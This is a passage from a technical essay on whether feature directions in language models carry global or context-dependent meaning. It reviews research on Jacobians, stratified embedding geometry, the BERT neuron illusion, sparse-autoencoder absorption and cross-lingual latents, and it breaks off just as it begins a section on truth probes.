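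A defender of global directions can also say that features are directions at every layer, and that the nonlinear units between layers compute new features from old ones. A purely linear network could only recombine the features it already had. The two units in $g$ made writing depend on location in one example, but they can also create a global direction. In the earlier example with no shared truth direction, the activation was $(s, 2ts)$, where $s$ is the sentence's polarity and $t$ its truth. Applying $g$ to that activation gives $t$ for all four sentences. If the network writes the result along a new direction, truth has a global reading direction from then on.

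Black and colleagues allow that directions can be meaningful, and they point out that the two views are identical within a polytope. But they argue that a complete list of feature directions would not be enough to predict what the network does next. Each combination of features interferes in its own way, and the interference affects which units switch on, so a prediction has to account for the particular combination unless the interference is always negligible. This seems right about later computation, but it doesn't show that a direction represents different features in different regions.

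### How much the local map varies in language models

If a network is nonlinear over the activations it uses, some vector must have different effects at different points. This geometric argument doesn't establish whether the differences are large enough to matter on real inputs.

Most current language models have smooth units and attention, so they don't have sharp polytopes. The counterpart of $A_k$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $J(x) = \partial f / \partial x$. Adding a small $v$ at $x$ changes the output by about $J(x)\,v$.

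Instead of using derivatives, one could look for a linear map that reproduces the model's output. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) did this by freezing the nonlinear parts of a model at their values for a particular input. The resulting map reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, but each input needed its own map. This is limited evidence of local meaning because Golden doesn't measure how much the maps differ. The maps also don't predict the effect of adding a small vector, because the nonlinear parts of the real model would respond to it.

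In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They replaced the activation after the first layer with blends of the two prompts' activations, moving gradually from one to the other. The output barely changed at first, jumped partway along, and then barely changed again. With prompts as similar as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Hundreds or thousands of units switched state along a path that had only one large jump, so most polytope boundaries seem to have very little effect on the output. The jump is still strong evidence for location dependence, because a step of the same size had little effect in one place and a large effect in another.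 Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. However, the blended activations may not be ones that any real text would produce.

Jacobians taken at real activations avoid that problem. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) found that a single layer's Jacobians were strongly correlated across prompts. The paper's steering method, which uses one fixed Jacobian per layer, outperformed the baselines at tasks such as reducing toxicity. However, some of the correlation arises because each layer adds its update to the vector it received, so every Jacobian contains the same identity matrix. Small differences between Jacobians at each layer can also compound over many layers.

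The Jacobian across half a network clearly varies with the input. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 768 exact Jacobians for each of four language models, computed from the middle layer to the last. The inputs included Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, recipes and contract clauses. The average Jacobian did not resemble the individual ones, either in how strongly it amplified vectors or in which directions it amplified most.

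They also measured how consistently a given direction acts. If $G_c$ is the Jacobian in context $c$, averaged over the later token positions that it affects, the context coherence of a unit vector $v$ is

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c\, G_c v \rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c \lVert G_c v \rVert}.$$

The coherence of $v$ is 1 if adding $v$ has the same effect in every context and 0 if the effects cancel out. In the honesty example, with equal numbers of honest and lying prompts, the coherence of $(1, 0)$ is 0.

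Ostrow and colleagues compared random directions with those that the average Jacobian amplifies most. The average Jacobian is the basis of the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into words. On new text, the amplified directions were reliably more coherent than random ones, and coherence declined steadily from the most amplified direction to the least. So some directions act much more consistently than others, and a researcher who computes a steering vector from a few prompts can't assume that it is one of the consistent ones. This may help explain why some steering vectors work only on some inputs.

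Training may also favor consistent directions. Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which a key reversed the meaning of the next symbol half the time. An ideal predictor would have a context coherence of 0 for that symbol, but the transformers' coherence was much higher.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) splits each Jacobian into two parts, one for the directions in which real activations vary around the input and one for the directions perpendicular to those. Much of the Jacobian lens's ability to translate activations came from the perpendicular part. But the directions of real variation matter most in ordinary use, because a small change to the text moves the activation along them. In the middle and late layers of three language models, the Jacobians restricted to these directions increasingly cancelled when averaged,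 though the individual matrices did not shrink in the same way.

This result is suggestive but hard to interpret, because the directions differ between inputs. Suppose the network copies every activation, and one input varies only along $(1, 0)$ while another varies only along $(0, 1)$. The restricted Jacobians partly cancel when averaged, even though the network does the same thing everywhere. The cancellation that Mackey and colleagues found could therefore come from the network's function, from the shape of the data (which may consist of separate pieces, or strata), or from both. Context coherence avoids this ambiguity because it follows the same vector through every context.

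## Strata in embedding space and what they imply for directions

A network's activations occupy only part of activation space, and several researchers report that this part is made of pieces with different numbers of dimensions. A direction along which activations vary in one piece may therefore point straight out of another, which seems to suggest that the direction's meaning is local.

### Manifolds, tangent spaces and strata

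A manifold of dimension $n$ is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that one can bend and stretch, without tearing, into a piece of ordinary $n$-dimensional space. The surface of a sphere is a manifold of dimension 2. The tangent space $T_x$ at a point $x$ contains the directions that a path within the manifold can take through $x$. On a sphere, it is the plane that touches the surface at $x$, and it tilts as $x$ moves.

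Now take a horizontal plane in three dimensions and pierce it with a vertical line:

$$X = \{(a, b, 0)\} \cup \{(0, 0, c)\}.$$

On the plane, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ span the tangent space, and on the line, $(0,0,1)$ does. The origin has no tangent space of this kind. Removing it from a small neighbourhood leaves three pieces, the two halves of the line and a disc without its centre. Removing a point from a line leaves two pieces, and removing a point from a disc or a solid ball leaves a single piece. So the neighbourhood of the origin doesn't match ordinary space of any dimension, and $X$ is not a manifold.

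$X$ is a stratified space, a union of smooth manifolds that may differ in dimension. Its strata are the origin (dimension 0), the rest of the line (dimension 1) and the rest of the plane (dimension 2). The definition in *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) also requires the edge of each stratum to lie in strata of lower dimension. The origin is the edge of both larger strata in $X$.

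The tests below also depend on a space's reach, which is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the space. A circle of radius 2 has a reach of 2, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The point $(\varepsilon, 0, \varepsilon)$ has two nearest points on $X$, one on the plane and one on the line, both at distance $\varepsilon$. This holds for any $\varepsilon > 0$, so $X$ has a reach of zero. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) notes that stratified spaces commonly lack the positive reach that methods for manifolds assume.

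### Token embeddings

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether the embeddings in a model's vocabulary could lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted the tokens within a distance $r$. If points are spread evenly over a manifold of dimension $n$, the count $v(r)$ grows like $r^n$ at small radii, so

$$\log v(r) \approx n \log r + \text{constant},$$

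and a plot of $\log v$ against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $n$. Strata bend this line. In the pierced plane, with $\lambda$ points per unit of length and $\mu$ per unit of area, the count around a point on the line at height $h$ is

$$v(r) = \begin{cases} 2\lambda r & r \le h, \\ 2\lambda r + \pi\mu\,(r^2 - h^2) & r > h. \end{cases}$$

The slope is 1 until the growing ball touches the plane, and then it jumps.

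The null hypothesis for each token was that its neighbourhood belongs to a manifold whose reach is at least some assumed value. Below that reach the slope should stay constant, so the test rejects the hypothesis when it finds a change of slope with a p-value below 0.001. A second, more permissive hypothesis allows the slope to fall, as it does for a long thin strip that looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away. Robinson and colleagues call such a space a fiber bundle. Only a rising slope, like the one in the pierced plane, counts against this second hypothesis.

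The preprint gives results for four models. The fourth column below is the number of tokens multiplied by 0.001.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Median slope, small radii | Median slope, large radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 108 | 5 |

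The observed counts are barely above chance if the threshold applies to each token separately. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, but judging by the values they list, the correction doesn't seem to cover the whole vocabulary. Across the four models, 93 rejections have p-values between 0.0003 and 0.001, where chance alone would give about 115. A strict correction, which divides a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tokens, would leave seven rejections, with at least one in each model. Those seven would still be enough to reject the null hypothesis for every model, but irregular tokens would look much rarer than they do in the raw counts.

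The rejecting tokens are a mixed group. GPT-2's include "Xan", "chemist" and "laughable", and Pythia's include "psychotic", "1990" and "ucky". Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but their lists share hardly any tokens. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, though chance rejections would also produce little overlap. Only 23 rejections, 19 of them in GPT-2, involve a rising slope, and only the one for "Xan" remains under the strict correction. The 23 include "affect", "monitor" and "wins", and Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may cause irregularities. This would fit the idea of strata, since such a word could lie where two regions of meaning meet. But many ordinary words have several meanings, and they don't compare the rejecting tokens with the rest of the vocabulary.

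Better evidence for strata comes from how much the local dimension varies. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), a forerunner of this work, estimated it from the same kind of count, without a formal test. GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit had a median dimension of about 16, and the other tokens had a median of 498. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) used a different measure and also found a range of dimensions. Tokens with low dimensions often had neighbours with related meanings. However, the exact numbers can depend heavily on the radius. Llemma's median is 4,096 at small radii and 11 at large ones. For each of the two Llemma tokens examined in the 2024 paper, about 100 tokens were all at the same distance, possibly because of rounding. Ties like these make the slope almost vertical.

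A rejection doesn't establish that the space has strata, because the space could instead be a manifold that bends more tightly than the test assumed. Robinson and colleagues chose the assumed reach by inspecting the curves for a random sample of tokens.

Both studies measured input embeddings. A token's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so it can't represent whether a sentence is true or whether a user is being deceived. The 2025 paper argues that irregularities in the embedding space nevertheless reach the model's output. It proves that a generic transformer preserves the shape of the space of token sequences if one collects more than $2wd/\ell$ but no more than $w$ tokens of output. Here $w$ is the context length, $d$ is the dimension of a manifold that contains the token embeddings, and $\ell$ is the number of coordinates in an embedding. For Mistral, with $w = \ell = 4{,}096$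 and $d = 48$, 97 tokens are enough. But the theorem allows for exceptions, and a trained transformer could be one. The theorem is also only about the shape of the space, which can stay the same even if the meaning of every direction in it changes.

### Embeddings of whole texts

Li and Sarwate looked for strata in the last hidden layer of several language models. They embedded 500 texts from each of six datasets (film reviews from three sources, Amazon reviews, tweets and news articles). They then trained a mixture of experts, a model in which a gating network decides how much weight to give each of several smaller models. Each of the seven experts had its own dictionary of 32 directions and rebuilt embeddings from a fixed number of them (8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32). If some embeddings lie in simpler strata than others, the gating network should send them to experts that use fewer directions.

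Texts from similar datasets tended to share a stratum. To estimate each stratum's dimension, Li and Sarwate counted the principal components needed to capture 75% of its variance. The five strata of Llama-3.2-1B had dimensions of 2, 16, 4, 16 and 13, and those of the older RoBERTa ranged from 5 to 15.

This is weak evidence that the strata are real. Li and Sarwate set the number of strata to five, so the method would have returned five pieces even from one smooth cloud. Unequal pieces of a smooth cloud can also need different numbers of components. The component count also isn't a local dimension, since a circle needs two components but has dimension 1.

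The gate's choices are not much more convincing. If the gate ignored the embedding and weighted all seven experts equally, the average number of directions would be 20. In RoBERTa, the averages for the five strata lie between 19.5 and 20.7. In Llama, one stratum stands out at 11.7, but the 2-dimensional stratum averages 18.4, close to the 16-dimensional strata.

Last-layer embeddings, unlike token embeddings, depend on context. But most of the disputed steering and probing results come from middle layers, which neither group measured. Outside language models, *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) reports clusters of differing dimension in the internal representations of a network trained on a game. Many networks probably have strata of some kind, even though these measurements are shaky.

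### From different tangent spaces to local meaning

If a layer's activations did form a pierced plane, data from the plane alone would not determine a probe's third weight, because a probe $w$ scores the point $(a, b, 0)$ as $w_1 a + w_2 b$ whatever $w_3$ is. No feature varies along $(0,0,1)$ there, and a steering vector in that direction would push activations to places where the network has no data. Training did not directly constrain what the network computes from such points, and in this sense the data leave the meaning of $(0,0,1)$ on the plane undefined.

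However, a direction whose meaning is undefined on a stratum does not have a *different* meaning there. Suppose a text has positive sentiment when $a > 0$ on the plane and when $c > 0$ on the line. The probe $(1,0,0)$ works perfectly on the plane but gives every point on the line a score of zero, so its AUROC there is 0.5 and transfer fails completely. Yet the probe $(1,0,1)$ classifies both strata correctly.

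This is true of any two flat strata whose tangent spaces $T_1$ and $T_2$ have no direction in common. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the feature's directions within each. A shared readout $u$ has to satisfy

$$u \cdot v = g_1 \cdot v \ \text{ for } v \in T_1, \qquad u \cdot v = g_2 \cdot v \ \text{ for } v \in T_2.$$

The two conditions can contradict each other only for a $v$ that lies in both tangent spaces. If the tangent spaces share no direction, a suitable $u$ exists for any $g_1$ and $g_2$, though each stratum may need its own constant. If they nearly share a direction, $u$ may need weights so large that noise obscures the signal. Two randomly placed strata with 16 and 13 dimensions, in a space with thousands, would almost certainly share no direction.

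So strata with entirely separate tangent spaces can neither refute nor support a global reading direction. They can't support one because $(1,0,1)$ may be only the sum of two unrelated local directions, like the sum of ten perpendicular truth directions described earlier. With such strata, though, we should expect a probe trained in one to often perform at chance in another.

Curvature can make directions local without any strata, as in the earlier circle of seasons, which is a single smooth manifold.

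### Three rays from one dictionary

Strata can also arise when every direction has one fixed meaning. Take a layer with three features, whose directions are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and let at most one be present at a time. The activations are then

$$(z, 0, 0), \quad (0, z, 0), \quad (0, 0, z), \qquad z \ge 0,$$

which form three rays that meet at the origin. Removing the origin leaves three pieces, so this is not a manifold. It is a stratified space with three one-dimensional strata, and each has a different tangent space. But the first coordinate gives the strength of the first feature at every point, and a single threshold works throughout. On the other two rays the first coordinate is zero because the feature is absent. The direction $(1,0,0)$ points away from both rays, as the argument for local meaning requires, and its meaning is perfectly clear.

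With enough data, these rays would also fail the slope tests. The number of points within distance $r$ of $(1,0,0)$ is proportional to $2r$ up to $r = 1$ and to $1 + r + 2\sqrt{r^2 - 1}$ after that. As the radius grows from 1 to 1.25, the count rises from 2 to 3.75, whereas on a straight line it would rise only to 2.5. The slope therefore increases, and the tests would reject both the manifold and the fiber bundle hypothesis for a network that uses one global dictionary.

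*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats data built from a sparse dictionary as a mixture of subspaces, each spanned by a few of the dictionary's columns. Mackey and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis implies a stratified space. At a typical activation, the directions of the active features span the tangent space, so the local dimension is the number of active features. A defender of global directions should therefore expect the dimension to vary. With three features and up to two active at once, the data form three quarter-planes that meet along three rays. With 1,000 features and the same limit, there are 499,500 quarter-planes.

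*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) moves the search for strata inside the network, to the representations that sparse autoencoders produce from residual stream activations. But an autoencoder uses the same dictionary for every input, so strata in its output would be little evidence against global directions.

Strata are not evidence for a global dictionary either. For example, one quarter-plane has features 1 and 2 active, and another has features 1 and 3 active. In one network, a sentence is true when $x_1 > 1$ on both quarter-planes, and $(1,0,0)$ is a global truth direction. In another, a sentence is true when $x_1 > 1$ on the first and when $x_1 < 1$ on the second. The direction $(1,0,0)$ lies in both tangent spaces but has opposite meanings in them, so no shared truth direction exists. The two networks can have identical activations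 and differ only in the labels, in which case measurements of dimension, curvature or reach could not tell them apart.

Researchers can test part of the linear representation hypothesis without labels, using only the geometry of activations. If activations are sums of features with fixed directions, each activation lies within its own tangent space, since scaling all its features up or down keeps it in the same stratum. On a circle centred on the origin, the activation is instead perpendicular to its tangent space. Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53, which it did with circles, and to reconstruct a sparse list of eight numbers. Projecting activations onto their tangent spaces preserved the reconstruction almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance. Projecting them onto the perpendicular directions preserved addition but badly damaged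 the reconstruction.

That experiment needed accurate tangent spaces. Estimating them from an activation's nearest neighbours gave noisy results, because some of the neighbours belonged to other strata. Mackey and colleagues got much better estimates by using Jacobians to carry tangent spaces forward from the input embeddings. Anyone comparing strata in a large model would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

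### Comparing a labelled concept across strata

Measuring whether a labelled concept's direction agrees across strata would decide whether that direction is global or local. The earlier test for regions can measure this, with strata as the regions. It requires middle-layer activations and an assignment to strata that doesn't use the labels. Neither Robinson's group nor Li and Sarwate made this comparison. Li and Sarwate's data would suit it well because five of their six datasets are standard for sentiment analysis, so a researcher could train a sentiment probe in one stratum and test it in the others.

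An AUROC near 0.5 in the other strata would be the hardest result to interpret, because two strata that share no directions would produce it even if no direction had changed its meaning. The researcher would then need to find strata whose tangent spaces overlap and compare the concept along their shared directions.

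## What one direction responds to across different texts

A simple way to compare regions is to take one direction, rank the sentences in each of several text collections along it, and read the top of each list. If the direction has one meaning, the top sentences should share the same pattern in every list. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in BERT the pattern often differed between lists, and they called this an interpretability illusion because each list looked convincing by itself.

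### The BERT experiment

The study ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base without fine-tuning it. The sentences were questions from the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and sentences from online novels (198,085). Each sentence's embedding was the final-layer activation, a list of 768 numbers, at a marker token that BERT places before the first word. The directions were either neurons, meaning the coordinate axes of this space, or random.

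Neuron 221 responded most strongly to a different kind of sentence in each of three text collections. Its top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Its top sentences in the question-answering dataset began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In its top sentences from the novels, characters took something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a persuasive explanation of the neuron that did not fit the other two.

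To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and marked any pattern they found. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

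Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The top sentences for random directions shared a theme as often as those for neurons did, although there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything in particular. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the collections lie in different parts of the embedding space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The far end of a direction is therefore in a different place for each collection. Second, the top sentences may share a theme because they are neighbors, as in the earlier example of a mathematical cluster. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, and another found 0.56.

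The evidence for the neighbor explanation is modest. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar they were to their nearest neighbors, using a score that is 1 when the two distributions match. The score averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are far below 1.

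Unusual sentences also take up many of the top places. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of those places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion still persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

### Counting words along the whole direction

A second test in the same study used every sentence instead of only the top ten. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in a collection into five equal groups by score and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the count rose at every step, or fell at every step, they called that neuron-word pair monotonic. The 768 neurons and 915 words made about 700,000 pairs.

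Within a single collection, between 22.7% and 29.6% of pairs were monotonic. Only 1.9% were monotonic in all four.

The chance baseline needs some care. Five counts can fall in $5! = 120$ orders, and two of those are monotonic, so chance alone would give $2/120$, or 1.7%. This is close to 1.9%, but it is the baseline for *one* collection. For four independent collections, it is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{60}\right)^4 \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000{,}000},$$

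which would probably yield no pairs at all, whereas BERT has about 13,000. A stricter baseline takes the rate observed in each collection and assumes that the collections are unrelated, which gives $0.270 \times 0.227 \times 0.296 \times 0.278 \approx 0.5\%$. The observed rate is nearly four times higher. The trends also tend to agree in sign. Pairs that rose in all four collections or fell in all four make up 1.6 of the 1.9 percentage points, whereas unrelated signs would agree in only one case in eight.

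BERT has some directions that track the same word everywhere, but other trends reverse from one collection to another. Among pairs that were monotonic in two collections, the sign differed in roughly 13% to 20% of cases, except between the two collections drawn from Wikipedia, where it differed in about 2%. Trends seem to carry over less reliably between collections that differ more.

The gap between a quarter and 1.9% probably overstates how local BERT's directions are. A word that occurs 100 times in a collection appears about 20 times in each group, give or take 4, and this noise can easily make a real trend look non-monotonic. The quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was" were most often monotonic. These are very common, so noise affects them least. They also have more to do with grammar and style than with topic, so the test gives weaker evidence that concepts like "music" or "war"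 have global directions.

### What top-scoring examples can't show

The top ten Quora sentences are 0.006% of that collection. They are weak evidence about the other sentences, which may have moderate scores for different reasons.

Top examples also mislead when a direction mixes several features, even if each feature is global. Suppose a neuron's score is $z_{\text{song}} + z_{\text{date}}$, the sum of the strengths of a song feature and a date feature. Quora questions often mention songs and rarely begin with dates, so the top questions are about songs. The top Wikipedia sentences begin with dates. Each feature adds to the score in the same way in both collections, even though the neuron seems to have changed its meaning. A fixed mixture of several global concepts could therefore produce neuron 221's three themes.

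Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a direction combines ten global concepts and each of its top ten sentences expresses a different one, so an annotator would find no pattern. The illusion therefore does not settle whether features are global or local, but it does show that a neuron's apparent meaning in one collection does not reliably predict its meaning in another.

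### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to remove this mixing. If each latent represents a single feature, its top examples should have the same theme in every collection of texts. But training an autoencoder to use few latents per input can make a latent depend on context even when the underlying feature doesn't.

One way this happens is feature splitting, in which a feature with one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical writing that split into separate latents for different branches of mathematics. The activating examples fit two explanations. The network may have a different feature for "the" in each branch, which would favor the local view. Or it may have one feature for "the" and others for the branches, and the autoencoder has merged them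 because they often occur together.

Human labels for latents can hide splitting. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined a set of human annotations and found 101 latents labeled "plural nouns", or 14% of the set. According to notes beside the labels, some of these latents are active only in algebra or in scientific contexts. The 101 aren't all fragments of one feature, since some come from different layers or models, but the label alone makes many of them seem more general than they are.

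The other problem is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and explained in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a network has a feature for words that start with S and a feature for the word "short", with perpendicular unit directions $a_0$ and $a_1$. The first feature is present whenever the second is, so the activation for "short" is $a_0 + a_1$, while the activation for "snake" is $a_0$ (ignoring its other features). A dictionary with latents along $a_0$ and $a_1$ reconstructs "short" with both latents active at strength 1, for a total activity penalty of 2. A dictionary that replaces $a_1$ with the mixed direction $(a_0 + a_1)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only that latent, at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Its reconstruction is also perfect and its penalty is lower, as long as the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short". Training therefore favors a latent that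 detects words starting with S, except "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a more general one, in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 in one of the model's autoencoders detects words that start with S well, but it doesn't activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on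 the model's answer about the first letter. They tested hundreds of language-model autoencoders, and all of them showed absorption.

The features in the toy case are global by construction. The dot product with $a_0$ is 1 for both "snake" and "short", so it still measures the feature correctly. The encoder causes the exception, so a latent that doesn't activate in some contexts is not good evidence that its direction has changed meaning there.

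Absorption is also hard to notice because a latent's top examples show only cases where it is active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the missing cases by having a language model write new texts similar to each latent's activating examples. Of 1,347 latents with easily interpretable examples, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor matches between the new texts and the real examples don't explain these failures. Annotators who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of those that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples.

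About 94% of these latents passed, which is a fairly good result for SAEs. However, Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost four fifths of the latents they sampled, because those latents activated too rarely or often did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Larger dictionaries also did worse on average.

### What happens when a shovel becomes yellow

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" to a description should add latents without removing the ones for "shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with prompts such as "This is a shovel", to which they added up to five compatible adjectives. They recorded the set of latents active on the noun each time. If $F(t_0)$ is the set for the bare noun and $F(t_k)$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of latents lost is

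$$R_k = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}.$$

Across 200 such sequences, the share was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But on synthetic data built from known features, sufficiently large autoencoders kept nearly all the latents they should have.

Absorption, in which "yellow shovel" might have a latent of its own, doesn't seem to explain the loss, since autoencoders designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also argue that interference from overlapping directions is too weak to account for the whole loss.

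In middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. Around 80% of these had values close to zero on the noun rather than strongly negative ones, so a small shift in the activation could have pushed many of them below the threshold. Other latents may have been correctly inactive. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should be active on "shovel" in "a shovel" but not in "a yellow shovel".

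The experiment makes it hard to treat the set of active latents as a list of an object's properties. It is much weaker evidence that any latent's direction changes meaning, because Bolik and colleagues measured which latents were active but didn't test what each one represented in the two prompts.

### Latents that follow the topic

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. It studies latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many of these latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of a single line. In one text, one latent in such a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference.

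Sun and colleagues then steered the model towards each end and asked a language model to judge which end's examples the output resembled. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These figures are for the 11 pairs on which steering worked best.

This is the strongest evidence from SAE latents for local meaning, because even the effect of adding the direction depends on what the text is about. A defender of global directions could reply that the direction might always indicate which of a text's current topics is active, much as "it" has one grammatical role but refers to different things. The direction's role would then be global, and only the topic it indicates would be local. Sun and colleagues suggest something similar, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out a general property that is hard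 to put into words.

### Descriptions in new domains

Most latents are active much less often and seem to have more stable content. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained autoencoders on the embeddings that medical search systems use. They described each latent using texts from one medical collection, and a small language model used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate the latent. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.44 on new texts from the same collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections, so the descriptions carry over in part. The low scores may be partly due to the model that made the predictions, since the averaged judgments of five medical experts reached 0.81. However, the experts' result covers only latents chosen for their high scores.

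Latents for more abstract concepts have generalized less well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best latents on one reading-comprehension dataset had an accuracy of about 0.8. Several of them also worked on equations with missing variables, but few worked on questions about celebrities, and they did badly on a set of yes/no questions. An earlier layer had good latents for these other datasets, but they were different ones. This could be splitting, or the network may have no general feature for answerability. An equation with an undefined variable and a question about an obscure person may be unanswerable in different senses.

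In image recognition, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on the original activations had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents from two types of autoencoder reached 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier had more supervision. Still, the activations may contain a good direction for a concept that the latents fail to detect.

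### The same latent in several languages

Translation allows a cleaner test because it changes the words while keeping the concept roughly the same. The clearest positive result is for grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each language and each concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a probe and found the 32 latents that influenced it most. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. In Llama, removing every latent shared by two or more languages reduced the probes' performance to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents reduced it to 64%.

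Latents that respond to slang are mostly language-specific. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" and "sick", so that recognizing the word was not enough to detect slang. For English, Hebrew and Russian, they listed the 100 latents whose activity increased most from the literal to the slang sense. Nine or ten latents, depending on the layer, were on all three lists, compared with an average of 0.74 expected by chance. About 210 were on only one. Some of these may be specific to particular words, since the Hebrew data covered 18 words and the Russian data 15. Steering with the shared latents also changed how formal the output was in six other languages.

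Some latents respond to a phrase in one language but not to its translation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes one that is active on "living room" but not on the French equivalent. Other latents are active across languages, but for uninteresting reasons. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), many of the latents most consistently active across six languages marked either punctuation just before a numerical answer or the start of a new step.

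Even a latent that is active in the right places in every language may have little effect on what the model does. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that start translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. They found 22 in each model that recurred across four combinations of source, target and prompt language. They then doubled each latent's activity or set it to zero, and measured translation quality. Only one latent in each model had the expected effect in all four combinations. The one in Gemma 2 continued to work in all 23 combinations they tried, and the one in Gemma 3 in all but one. The other 21 in each model had small or inconsistent effects, though they might still indicate the same thing in every language.

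## Truth probes that fail to transfer between tasks

Researchers choose a linear probe's concept in advance, so they don't have to guess what it represents, as they do with a latent. Truth is the most widely studied concept. Simple factual sentences are clearly true or false, and researchers can build many datasets of them that differ in topic, grammar and wording. If truth has a global direction, a probe trained on statements about the locations of cities should also work on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

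### Two kinds of label

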